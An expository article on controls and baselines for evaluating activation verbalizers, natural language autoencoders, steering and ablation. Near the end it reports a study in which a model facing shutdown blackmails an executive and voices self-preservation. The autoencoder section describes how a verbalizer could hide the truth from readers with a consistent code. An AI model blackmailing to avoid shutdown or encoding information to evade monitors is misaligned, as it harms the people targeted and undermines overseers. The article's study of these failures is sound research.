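An activation verbalizer is a language model, so it writes fluent text whatever vector it receives. The main methods differ in how they pass it the vector. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure used in Patchscopes and SelfIE. The model under study, called the target model, reads an input, and the researcher copies its last-token activation from one layer. The verbalizer then reads a separate prompt containing a placeholder token. Partway through the verbalizer's computation, the researcher replaces the placeholder's activation with the copied one, and the verbalizer continues the text from there. The verbalizer is not trained for this task and is usually a copy of the target model, which already uses activations of the same kind.

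LatentQA trains the verbalizer on questions about activations with known answers, and inserts the activations of all the input's tokens. Activation Oracles also learn from questions, and from predicting the words before or after the token that the activation came from. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives the formula for the insertion. If *r* is the oracle's own vector at the placeholder after its second block of layers, and *h* is the activation under study, then *r* becomes

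$$r+\|r\|\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

The oracle thus receives the direction of *h*, scaled to the length of its own vector.

All these verbalizers choose each word $y_j$ from a probability distribution that depends on the activation *h*, the question or prompt *q*, and the words written so far:

$$P(y_j\mid h,\;q,\;y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})$$

A verbalizer that ignores the activation *h* can still use the question and what it learned in training. When asked "What country is this place located in?", it can name a common country and sometimes be right. Training on questions and answers also teaches it which answers are frequent and how the references phrase them. Giving the right kind of answer, guessing correctly and matching the references' phrasing can all raise a similarity score, so the floor score can be far above zero.

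### Brain recordings and random noise

The clearest demonstration comes from attempts to decode text from the brain. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. EEG-to-text systems use a pretrained language model to reconstruct the sentence a person was reading from these recordings. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) replaced the recordings with random numbers to see how far the scores would fall.

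Jo and colleagues used EEG recordings of people reading film reviews and Wikipedia sentences. For each word, each system received 840 numbers summarising the EEG signal while the reader's eyes rested on that word. They trained one copy of each system on these numbers and another on random ones, then tested both copies on both kinds of input, using sentences that were not in the training data.

They also scored the systems both with and without teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct previous words at every step and only has to predict the next one. Earlier studies had used teacher forcing, but in real use the correct words are unknown and the model has to continue from its own. The table gives BLEU-1, which counts only single words, on a scale from 0 to 100.

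| Language model | Trained and tested on EEG | Trained and tested on noise |
|---|---|---|
| BART, correct previous words supplied | 39.31 | 39.69 |
| BART, generating freely | 13.69 | 14.22 |
| T5, correct previous words supplied | 43.50 | 43.63 |
| T5, generating freely | 16.64 | 15.54 |

BART can reach a BLEU-1 of 39 without any brain signal, so that score is not evidence of reading the brain. The score comes entirely from BART's knowledge of English and the words supplied to it. When BART generates freely, the score drops by about two thirds, and the floor is still around 14. The freely generated texts are unrelated to the references. For a lukewarm film review, BART generated a statement from EEG that a man won election to the US House of Representatives in 1946, and text from noise about a man's education at the University of Virginia. The noise output shares only the word "a" with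 the review, and the EEG output shares no words with it.

T5 scores slightly higher with EEG than with noise when it generates freely. The EEG-trained T5's score also fell to 15.42 when Jo and colleagues tested it on noise, which is consistent with it having learned to use the recordings a little. But unfamiliar input might also disrupt a model that has learned nothing useful from EEG. Such gaps can be misleading. Another model, Pegasus, had a larger gap than T5 on a second mix of datasets, scoring 10.57 with EEG and 9.08 with noise. But the EEG-trained Pegasus scored 11.14 when tested on noise, so its advantage did not come from using the recordings.

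Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, repeated the noise test with eight models. On the same public recordings, they could not statistically distinguish EEG scores from noise scores, including T5's (16.59 for EEG and 15.50 for noise). They then collected new recordings in which each participant silently recalled the same sentences 4 or 16 times over several days. They also trained models to predict a sentence's embedding from the EEG, instead of scoring generated text. The correlation between predicted and true embeddings was 9% to 17% with EEG and 1% to 7% with noise.

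That is better evidence that EEG carries some information about language, but the noise baseline is suspect. For all eight models, the noise correlation given for the new dataset equals the one for the old dataset to two decimal places, although the sentences differ, so it may never have been measured on the new sentences. The models may also have seen the test sentences in training, because participants repeated the sentences across sessions, and recognising a known sentence is much easier than decoding a new one.

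A floor can be high even without a trained decoder. Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, searched a video dataset's training captions for the single sentence that scored best when used to caption every test video. "A man is playing" reached a BLEU of 30.6, compared with 47.9 for a strong captioning model. The setup favored a high score because the search used the test references and each video had up to 41 of them to match. On an image dataset with five references per picture, the best fixed sentence scored only 9.1, compared with 34.4 for a captioning model, so a floor measured on one dataset is a poor estimate of the floor on another.

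Some metrics separate a fixed sentence from a captioning model better than others. CIDEr, a captioning metric that gives more weight to words that are rare across the references, scored "A man is playing" at 0.15 and the strong model at 0.78. The gap was smaller with BERTScore. On a second video dataset, one fixed sentence had a rescaled BERTScore of 0.500, and a trained captioning model had 0.605.

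### Questions the input already answers

A verbalizer can also score well because the task doesn't require the information the study is about. Li and colleagues reran a common test in which the target model reads a text that mentions, say, the United States, and the verbalizer must name the country's currency. They added a baseline in which the same language model read the input text and the question, without access to the activations.

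| Target model and verbalizer | LatentQA | Patchscopes | Input text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

*Average accuracy over six kinds of fact.*

The baseline matched LatentQA on Llama and beat it on Ministral. The study scored answers by string match, not a similarity metric, and counted an answer as right if the correct word appeared anywhere in the first 20 tokens. If anything, this rule favoured the verbalizers. The baseline tends to be wordy and can run out of tokens before it reaches the answer, while Patchscopes gets one attempt for every layer of the verbalizer and needs only one to succeed. The problem was the task, so a better metric would not have helped. The verbalizers' answers were often right, and experts would have marked them right too, but we can't tell from a right answer about the dollar whether it came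 from the target model's activations or from the verbalizer's own knowledge.

LatentQA still depends on the activations, because it never sees the input and has to learn from them that the text is about the United States. To check whether it needs only the input's content, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama. Llama's average accuracy was also 0.64. The test therefore measures how well the input can be recovered from the activations. That is a legitimate finding for a study to report, but the test can't support a claim about what the target model knows or how it processes the input.

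Li and colleagues invented people with made-up countries, foods and games to separate the two models' knowledge, then trained the target model on these people's biographies. The target model learned the facts, but LatentQA and Patchscopes scored zero on every attribute. Li and colleagues then trained the verbalizer on a larger set of such facts. Average accuracy over the six attributes was then 0.24 for LatentQA and 0.35 for Patchscopes.

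They then applied the trained verbalizer to a target model that had never seen the invented people. LatentQA scored 0.27 and Patchscopes 0.37, no lower than before, so the earlier apparent success is not evidence that the verbalizer reads knowledge of these people from the target model's activations. Some of the hits will be lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes guesses many times.

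### Answer style in a ranking of verbalizers

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* ranks verbalizers by similarity to reference answers. Its system, UAV, uses a learned adapter to turn an activation into 64 vectors, which the verbalizer processes as if they were words. The study compares UAV with four earlier methods on 1,500 questions. The scores below are for activations from Qwen3-4B.

| Method | Trained to answer questions | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | chrF |
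|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAV | yes | 0.254 | 0.344 | 0.261 |
| LatentQA | yes | 0.235 | 0.327 | 0.249 |
| Activation Oracle | yes | 0.198 | 0.234 | 0.231 |
| Patchscopes | no | 0.065 | −0.190 | 0.124 |
| SelfIE | no | 0.064 | −0.199 | 0.122 |

The metrics rank the methods in the same order. However, the language model Qwen3-14B wrote the questions and answers for both UAV's training and the test. A verbalizer trained on such answers learns their length and common phrases as well as how to read activations. Patchscopes and SelfIE work without this training, so their outputs are not fitted to references that are two words long or that describe a tone "as seen in phrases like" some quotation.

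Some of the study's examples show that an answer can score well by matching the reference's style while getting the subject wrong. One reference answer says that the rapid development of science and technology drives the demand for solid-state drives. UAV's answer keeps the sentence pattern but replaces the drives with measuring instruments, and its ROUGE-L of 0.773 is among the best in its category. Short answers can score low even when they are roughly right. "Catholic church" scores 0.40 against "a Latin Church diocese of the Catholic Church", only slightly more than "The Kita-ku district" scores against "Nishinari-ku" (0.33), although Kita-ku is the wrong part of Osaka.

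The published scores suggest that style accounts for a large part of the gap between trained and untrained methods, though they don't allow a precise estimate. On classification questions, SelfIE has 39% of UAV's ROUGE-L but 69% of its chrF. Because chrF emphasizes recall, it penalizes long answers less than ROUGE-L does, so SelfIE's disadvantage on ROUGE-L probably includes a penalty for wordiness.

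A training experiment in the same study supports the same conclusion. A version of UAV trained only on classification and summary questions had a BERTScore of 0.143 on fact questions. Further training on fact questions raised this to 0.366 and lowered the score on the original tasks from 0.314 to 0.195. The target model's activations contained the same information before and after. The adapter also changed during this training, so the verbalizer may have become better at extracting facts. Still, training on one type of question was enough to raise BERTScore by twice the gap between UAV and the Activation Oracle.

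UAV does read something from the activations, so style cannot fully explain its scores. On facts and summaries, the full system did much better than the tuned decoder without an activation, and it also beat a version trained on randomly mismatched activations and answers. The decoder without an activation did well only on classification questions. But the study ran these controls only for UAV, so nobody knows how much of LatentQA's 0.235 or the Activation Oracle's 0.198 would remain without an activation.

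The order of the trained methods is also fragile. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, UAV scored a ROUGE-L of 0.286, LatentQA 0.285 and the Activation Oracle 0.273. Most of the Activation Oracle's deficit on Qwen comes from fact questions, where it scored 0.129. It scored 0.263 on the same questions with Llama, so the low score may be due more to the Qwen set-up than to the method.

The study adds bootstrap confidence intervals and two LLM judges. The bootstrap resamples the 1,500 questions many times with replacement, keeping the two methods' scores for each question together, and records how their average difference varies. UAV's average ROUGE-L score is 0.056 higher than the Activation Oracle's (95% interval 0.045 to 0.066) and 0.019 higher than LatentQA's (0.009 to 0.028). The methods rank in the same order as before because the bootstrap reuses the same scores. If style affects those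 scores, it affects them in every resample too. Even by ROUGE-L, UAV beat LatentQA on only 54% of questions.

The judges read the source text and graded 150 answers from 0 to 5, once for topic and once for detail. All 150 answers came from UAV, so the grades provide no independent evidence about the ranking.

| Task | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Topic grade of 3 or more | Detail grade of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
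| Fact retrieval | 0.233 | 0.374 | 64–70% | 24–30% |
| Comprehension | 0.297 | 0.343 | 40–54% | 24–26% |
| Summary in one sentence | 0.204 | 0.247 | 8–16% | 4–6% |

*Ranges cover the two judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-14B.*

The judges rank the tasks differently from ROUGE-L. Comprehension scores highest on ROUGE-L, while fact retrieval scores highest on both the judges' topic grades and BERTScore. Summaries score just below fact retrieval on ROUGE-L, but the judges found few summaries that even had the right topic. With 50 answers per task, the judges' percentages are rough, but a gap of about 50 points is far larger than sampling error.

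### Scoring by reconstruction

One way to avoid references altogether is to ask whether the description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed this approach at Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder consists of a verbalizer, which turns an activation *h* into a text *z*, and a reconstructor, which turns *z* back into a vector $\hat h$. Both start as copies of the target model, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. They first learn from summaries of the input text written by Claude. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for texts from which the reconstructor recovers *h*. The score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

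$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing $\bar h$ scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

This removes the problem of answer style, because a stock phrase that occurs in every description doesn't help distinguish one activation from another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked that the reconstructor relies on the meaning of the text. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its bullet points or translating it into French lowered FVE only slightly. On five tests with known answers, the descriptions became more informative during training, although the gain was sometimes small. On a classification test, the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge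 that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five, so these tests share the limitation that Li and colleagues found.

A description can have a high FVE and still be false. The verbalizers made false statements about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat as FVE rose. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations. On average, deleting a true statement damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too inconsistent to show whether an individual statement was true. FVE also can't be used to rank autoencoders for different models. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three but the best results on four of the five tests.

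The strongest evidence against FVE as a measure of truth comes from autoencoders that first learned implausible descriptions instead of sensible summaries. Denamganaï reports that one such autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, although judges found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible. This is possible because a false description can still be informative. If a verbalizer always describes cooking texts as naval history and legal texts as poetry, the reconstructor can learn which description goes with which kind of text.

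Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that readers will learn the truth. Suppose the verbalizer swaps "cat" and "dog" in every description, and the reconstructor swaps them back before rebuilding the activation. Every reconstruction score stays the same, but a person who reads the description gets the wrong animal. The same holds for any consistent relabelling. Paraphrase tests might not detect such a code, because translating "dog" into French preserves its meaning and the reconstructor could still swap it back.

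Denamganaï therefore scored the descriptions by how well they help a judge identify a true account of a conversation. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote a true account and several versions with one or two claims changed. An LLM judge then ranked the accounts using a description of an activation from the conversation. A true account may look more natural than the altered versions even without evidence, so Denamganaï repeated the ranking with shuffled evidence as a baseline. The score is the share of the gap between this baseline and a perfect ranking that the judge closed with the real evidence. The judge closed 92% to 100% of the gap when it read the conversation itself. With the autoencoders' descriptions, it closed 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. It closed 19% with an Activation Oracle's answers and at most 7% with the logit lens, which lists the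 words an activation makes most likely.

The descriptions helped far more with an easier task. For Qwen, readers who only had to identify which conversation a description was about gained 58% to 74%. The descriptions convey the topic but lose most of the detail. A private code between the verbalizer and its reconstructor was probably not the main reason, because for Qwen a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer worked just as well on its descriptions.

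In another test, Denamganaï asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, could detect when it had, but the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint. A low score for decoded text is therefore weak evidence that the activation lacks the information, because the verbalizer may have left it out.

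### Rescaling between a floor and a ceiling

FVE and Denamganaï's gain both measure how far a score has moved from a floor towards a ceiling. A researcher can do the same with any similarity metric. Suppose a share *q* of the decoded texts carry the information under study and have an average score of *C*, the ceiling. The rest carry none of it and average *F*, the floor. The average over all texts is then

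$$S=qC+(1-q)F,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{S-F}{C-F}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

Decoded text often recovers only part of the information, so *q* is best read as a position on a scale from 0 (no better than the floor) to 1 (as good as the ceiling). If a text scores below its noise floor, as BART's freely generated text did, its *q* is negative whatever the ceiling.

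Linear changes to the metric do not affect *q*. If every score *s* becomes $as+b$, with *a* positive, *b* cancels in both differences and *a* cancels in the ratio. Raw and baseline-rescaled BERTScores from the same encoder therefore give the same *q*. BERTScore's built-in baseline cannot replace *F*, however, because a verbalizer scores above that baseline without any activation once it has learned the references' style.

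For the same reason, each verbalizer needs its own floor. For example, suppose two hypothetical verbalizers score 0.30 and 0.26, with a ceiling of 0.60. If shuffling the activations lowers the first score to 0.25 and the second to 0.12, the rescaled scores are 0.05/0.35 = 0.14 and 0.14/0.48 = 0.29, which reverses their order. In comparisons like the one in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, this could happen to any pair of methods whose decoders differ in how well they guess.

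Which floor to run depends on the claim.

| Floor | What to do | What a score above the floor supports |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Replace each activation with a random vector of the same length | The verbalizer uses its input |
| Shuffled activations | Pair each question with the activation from another text | The output depends on this particular text |
| Input text only | Give the verbalizer's base model the text and the question, with no activation | The activation adds something that the text does not reveal |
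| Another model's activations | Run the same text through a model that lacks the knowledge or training under study | The output reflects this target model |

Replacing activations with noise is the easiest control to run and the least convincing. A random vector is unlike anything the verbalizer saw in training and may make it write nonsense, which sets the baseline score too low. Jo and colleagues dealt with this by also training a copy of their decoder on noise, so that it could learn everything except how to read the signal. The same precaution suits any trained verbalizer if the budget allows a second training run. Shuffled activations avoid most of the problem without retraining because they are real activations.

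The way activations are shuffled has to suit what the test is meant to measure. If the activation for a question about a film comes from a chemistry abstract, a verbalizer can beat the shuffled baseline just by recognising the topic. Swapping activations between two film reviews is harder and better tests whether the verbalizer recovers details. Performance on topics and details can differ widely. Denamganaï reports gains of 58% to 74% for telling conversations apart, but 12% for spotting changed details.

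A verbalizer must score above the input-text baseline to support the claim that it reveals something about the target model beyond its input, and LatentQA did not do so in the test by Li and colleagues. The same result on Llama is a success if the claim is that the activation preserves the content of the input, because the baseline is then the upper limit on the score.

A floor can also apply to single items. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions follow arithmetic on activations. For example, adding the activations for "Greece" and "Oslo" and subtracting the one for "Athens" should give a description that mentions Norway. The descriptions named the expected word in 80% to 87% of cases. But "Oslo" alone might be enough to bring up Norway, so they looked separately at analogies where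 the activation for the word in Oslo's position never evoked the answer by itself. The rate was still 77% to 82%. They scored each description by searching for one word, so its style hardly affects the score.

A second human reference can be a poor ceiling because it can score lower than a machine's output. Caglayan and colleagues scored human captions for images against other people's captions of the same images and got a BLEU of 19.5, while a captioning model scored 30.3 against the same number of references. People describe a picture differently, and a model tends to write a typical caption that overlaps with most of their descriptions. With 19.5 as the ceiling, the model would seem to recover more than 100% of the information. A better ceiling for a verbalizer is the score of its own decoder, trained on the same questions but answering from the source text, which keeps the style constant.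 Li and colleagues trained a model of this kind for their reconstruction test.

Rescaling cannot repair a metric that misses the relevant difference. If a wrong name costs almost nothing in ROUGE-L, a text with the wrong name will still land near the ceiling. Rescaling also magnifies noise when the floor and ceiling are close. If *S*, *F* and *C* have independent standard errors $\sigma_S$, $\sigma_F$ and $\sigma_C$, then approximately

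$$\text{SE}(q)\approx\frac{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2+(1-q)^2\sigma_F^2+q^2\sigma_C^2}}{C-F}$$

With a BERTScore floor of 0.84, a ceiling of 0.86 and standard errors of 0.005, a *q* of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.31 if the errors are independent, which makes it nearly meaningless. The errors are usually not independent, because most experiments use the same texts in all three conditions. Resampling the texts and recomputing *S*, *F* and *C* on each resample gives a more accurate interval.

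## Measuring how an intervention changed the output

To measure how much steering, ablation or finetuning changed a model's output, researchers often compare the new output with the original and treat low similarity as evidence of an effect. But a language model normally picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, so two outputs from the original model also differ. Unless the researchers measure that difference too, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the intervention.

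### Ordinary variation between samples

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher samples ten answers to each prompt with steering and ten without, then computes the embedding similarity between answers to the same prompt. The mean similarity is 0.71 between two unsteered answers and 0.66 between a steered and an unsteered answer, so steering lowers it by 0.05. Without the unsteered comparison, the researcher could attribute the whole 0.34 difference from a similarity of 1 to steering, when sampling alone accounts for 0.29 of it.

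Even this excess might only mean that steering made the answers more varied, without moving them in any particular direction. To find out, the researcher also has to compare the steered answers with each other. Let $W_u$ be the mean similarity of two unsteered answers, $W_s$ that of two steered answers, and *C* that of one of each. If every embedding has length 1, and $\bar u$ and $\bar s$ are the average embeddings of the two groups, then over many samples

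$$\|\bar u-\bar s\|^2 = W_u+W_s-2C$$

If pairs of steered answers also have a mean similarity of 0.71, this comes to 0.10. If their mean similarity is 0.62, it comes to 0.01, which means the steered answers scatter more widely around almost the same average. Ten answers make 45 pairs but only ten independent texts, so a confidence interval should come from resampling the prompts rather than the pairs.

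Even with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token, a small change in probabilities can produce a very different text. The unmodified model gives the same answer every time, but suppose it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.41 as the first word and "It" a probability of 0.40. Any disturbance that reverses this order changes the first word, and the model builds the rest of its answer on that word. The two texts may then be as different as two random samples, although the intervention moved the probabilities by only about a hundredth.

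One control is an intervention of the same size that should have no specific effect. *From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026) built a steering vector that makes models explain things by analogy. An LLM judge's combined score for analogy, fluency and relevance rose from 3.22 to 3.94 out of 5 with this vector, but stayed at about 3.22 with random vectors of the same length. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a control closer to the real procedure. It built a vector as usual from the difference between two groups of examples, but assigned the examples to the groups at random.

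Ablation, or removing part of a model, needs the same kind of control. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) switched off 512 of a reasoning model's 1,920 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They chose heads that focus on a few earlier sentences. Accuracy on maths problems fell from 64.1% to 27.7%, but it also fell to 37.3% when they switched off a control set with the same number of heads in each layer. Removing almost any heads would therefore have caused about 27 points of the 36-point drop, and only about 10 points are specific to the chosen ones. Excluding unfinished answers left the gap at 10 points, so they don't explain it.

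### Comparing a model before and after finetuning

A researcher who knows what effect to expect can compare the steered text with examples of that effect instead of with the original output. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, using models finetuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking cakes or risky financial advice. They ran each finetuned model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens. They then scaled up this difference and added it to the finetuned model's activations while it answered 20 ordinary chat prompts. They used the greatest strength at which a language model still judged the text coherent.

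The score was the average cosine similarity between the answers and 500 samples of the finetuning data, computed with the encoder Qwen3 Embedding 0.6B. The experiment also included several baseline comparisons.

| Texts compared | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Finetuning texts with each other | A ceiling: how alike the training texts are |
| Unsteered answers with finetuning texts | A floor: how much the model's answers resemble its training data without steering |
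| Steered and unsteered answers with ordinary chat data | A check on whether steering moves the answers away from normal chat |

Steering produced text highly similar to the finetuning data. The similarity fell when Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated text into the training data, and it approached the baseline in all three models they trained on two unrelated texts for every finetuning text. This is good evidence that the score responds to what the model learned. The ceiling also fell as they added unrelated text, because a mixed dataset is less uniform. Each mixture therefore needs its own ceiling.

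A high score of this kind can show that the steered text is about the same subject as the training data, but not that it makes the same claims. For example, one of the false facts is that cakes should bake at 450 degrees, and a steered recipe with a sensible temperature would probably score about as well as one that gave 450. Similarly, cautious and reckless advice about shares are both close in topic to a dataset of reckless advice.

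Another experiment in the study suggests how large this gap can be. An LLM agent received the steered answers, along with words decoded from the activation differences, and tried to work out what each model had learned. With five chances to question the models, it identified at least the broad objective for 91% of them, but gave the specific details required for one of the top two grades for only 30%. An agent that could only chat with the models scored 39% and 1% on the same two measures, even with 50 chances.

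Text format can also raise the score. The false facts came from synthetic documents, so if a steered model starts writing documents instead of chat answers, its text may become more similar to them whatever the subject. Comparing the steered answers with documents used to train a different model would provide a useful extra baseline. Text from the cake model should be more similar to the cake documents than to documents about drug approval.

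The similarity score can also miss an effect. Minder and colleagues steered a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. When they asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the output included "a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving". The agent also identified the preference for cats. But text about cats is no more similar to a list of numbers than other text is, so the score would have shown little or no effect. Minder and colleagues sensibly left this model out of the similarity analysis, but researchers who don't know in advance what a model has learned may not realise that the score could miss it.

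One ablation experiment avoided comparing generated texts. It replaced the part of the finetuned model's activations along the difference vector with the corresponding part from the original model, then measured how well the finetuned model predicted fixed texts. Predictions of the finetuning data became worse in all three models tested, and predictions of unrelated text improved in two.

As a control, Minder and colleagues used the difference between activations at two random positions in chat data. They argue that a purely random vector may point in a direction the model hardly uses, which would make the control's effect too small. That concern also applies to Xu's random vectors. Both kinds of control had effects near zero, except in Gemma 3 1B, where replacing activations along any direction was disruptive.

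### When a resampled sentence counts as different

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and researchers can test how one sentence in it affects the answer by making the model write that sentence again. Bogdan and colleagues cut the chain just before a sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the sentence. They used 20 solutions to ten maths problems that the model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, solves between 25% and 75% of the time. Because they compare two distributions of answers, ordinary sampling variation affects both.

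The model often writes nearly the same sentence again, and those continuations don't reveal what would have happened without it. Bogdan and colleagues therefore keep only the continuations whose new sentence *T* has a cosine similarity below 0.8 with the original sentence *S*, according to a small encoder called all-MiniLM-L6-v2. If *A* is the final answer,

$$\text{importance}(S)=D_{KL}\big[\,p(A\mid T\text{ differs from }S)\ \big\|\ p(A\mid S)\,\big],\qquad D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

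The similarity score determines which samples the result is based on, even though it does not appear in the result. In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The most important sentence proposes calculating the number's decimal value first. The study lists five alternatives the model wrote at this point, two of which led to the right answer. One of those two, "Let me try converting the number to decimal first", proposes the same plan in different words.

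If that sentence falls below the cutoff, it counts as different, and two of five alternatives succeed. If it falls above the cutoff, the analysis drops it, and one of four succeeds. Suppose the original sentence leads to the right answer 90% of the time (an invented figure). Its importance is then 0.75 if the alternative is kept and 1.19 if it is dropped. With 100 continuations, one misplaced sentence matters much less, but an encoder that regularly mis-scores rewordings would distort the result just as much.

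The cutoff of 0.8 is the median similarity between original and resampled sentences in the data, so about half of the pairs count as different regardless of what they mean. If a model nearly always repeated itself, the median might be 0.97, and half of the near-copies would count as different. A follow-up, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), also uses the median but with another encoder, bert-large-nli-stsb-mean-tokens, so the two studies could classify the same pair of sentences differently.

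Neither study reports results for other cutoffs. Bogdan and colleagues compare their measure with a version that keeps every continuation, and the relation between the two varies considerably by sentence and sentence type, so the filter clearly affects the estimates. Repeating the analysis at cutoffs of, say, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 would show whether the filter also affects the conclusions.

Their main conclusion is that sentences that make plans or express doubt matter more than sentences that carry out calculations. The filter could favour this result because an encoder gives a resampled calculation with one wrong digit almost the same embedding as the original. The analysis would therefore tend to drop that resample, even though changing a digit is a good way to test whether the calculation matters.

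Another bias works in the opposite direction. Even if a sentence has no effect, the estimated importance is above zero, because two finite samples never match exactly. With *k* possible answers, all fairly common, and with *n* and *m* continuations in the two groups, the expected value is roughly

$$\frac{k-1}{2}\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right)$$

For two answers and 100 continuations in each group, this floor is 0.01. It rises to 0.055 if only ten of the resampled continuations pass the filter. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates from fewer than about ten differing samples are unreliable. Calculations produce fewer differing samples than plans do, so this bias inflates the estimated importance of calculations and cannot explain why plans score higher. Attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences also attend more to sentences with plans and doubts than to calculations, and this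 evidence doesn't depend on the cutoff.

Macar and colleagues rely more heavily on the cutoff. They studied a scenario in which a model learns that it is about to be shut down, finds compromising information about the executive responsible, and sometimes resorts to blackmail. They tested whether statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" contribute to the decision to blackmail. Because a model can repeat a removed idea later, they kept only continuations in which no later sentence resembled the removed one. Self-preservation statements then had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003, and plans had a higher importance. Without the stricter filter, all types of sentence had looked about equally important.

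The stricter filter tests every later sentence, so it has many chances to reject a chain by mistake. If an unrelated sentence has a 1% chance of exceeding the cutoff, only 37% of chains with 100 later sentences pass ($0.99^{100}$), and the chains that pass are disproportionately short. The opposite error is more worrying for this result. If a reworded self-preservation statement falls below the cutoff, the filter counts a chain that still contains the idea as free of it, which pushes the estimated importance towards zero. Macar and colleagues already use a language model to label sentences by type, so they could check how many of the chains that pass still contain a sentence labelled as self-preservation.

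An insertion experiment supports their conclusion. They added sentences to the chain of thought and had an LLM judge classify what the model did. Handwritten sentences had little effect regardless of content, so their failure to change the blackmail rate is weak evidence that the content doesn't matter. Sentences that the model had produced at that point were more effective, and some kinds eliminated blackmail entirely. Self-preservation statements had almost no effect even when the model had produced them.

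### Broken text

An intervention that is too strong makes a model repeat itself or write nonsense. This text is very different from the original output, so in a sweep over steering strengths, the setting that broke the model may have the lowest similarity score and appear to have the strongest effect. Comparing with resampled outputs doesn't solve this, because the change really is larger than ordinary variation. A rise in the similarity of the steered outputs to each other can be a warning. If it goes from 0.71 to 0.95, for example, the model may be writing nearly the same thing every time.

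Xu's analogy vector made the output collapse at high strengths because it contained the direction for "Imagine", a common way to open an analogy. That direction made up about 10% of the vector's length, and removing it shortened the vector by only 1% to 5%. Even with the corrected vector, Gemma 2 models scored best at a strength of 1.0 and collapsed from 1.5, while Qwen 2.5 models were still improving at 2.0. A strength that is moderate for one model can therefore make another model's output collapse.

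Researchers often use perplexity to check whether the text is still fluent. For a text of *T* tokens,

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

where *p* is the probability a language model gives each token after reading the ones before it. Low perplexity means predictable text, and a loop is very predictable. Suppose a model writes 20 tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, then repeats them until it reaches 100 tokens, and each repeated token has a probability of 0.98. The perplexity is 1.6. Ordinary text in which every token has a probability of 0.3 has a perplexity of 3.3, so by this measure the broken text looks twice as good.

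In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) steer models with random vectors so that a detector can later identify which model wrote a text. They point out that perplexity here mainly measures how far the output has moved from the original model's, rather than its quality, and they use a separate quality classifier to choose the steering strength.

Their results for unsteered text also show how much perplexity depends on what the scoring model is given first. They used perplexity to separate a model's own news summaries from human ones, and measured success by AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random pair of one model summary and one human summary correctly. The AUROC was 99.7% when the scoring model, Ministral-3-8B, was given the prompt with the article. Without the prompt it was 32.3%, below the chance level of 50%, because the human summaries tended to be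 more predictable than the model's. A study that reports the perplexity of steered text should therefore state whether the calculation included the prompt.

Repetition is easier to measure directly. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used system prompts to instruct models to be dishonest or dismissive, then used steering to restore honesty or compassion. They counted repeated four-word sequences and reused sentences, and reported the same counts for unsteered conversations, which also become more repetitive as they go on.

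One study tested uniform steering, which changes every token's activation by the same amount, and two selective methods that change only activations on the wrong side of a boundary. Under uniform steering, the share of four-word sequences repeated within an answer rose from about 4% to 18% over the course of conversations that called for compassion. At high strengths, individual answers also grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, close to the limit of 1,024, which suggests that many never reached a natural end.

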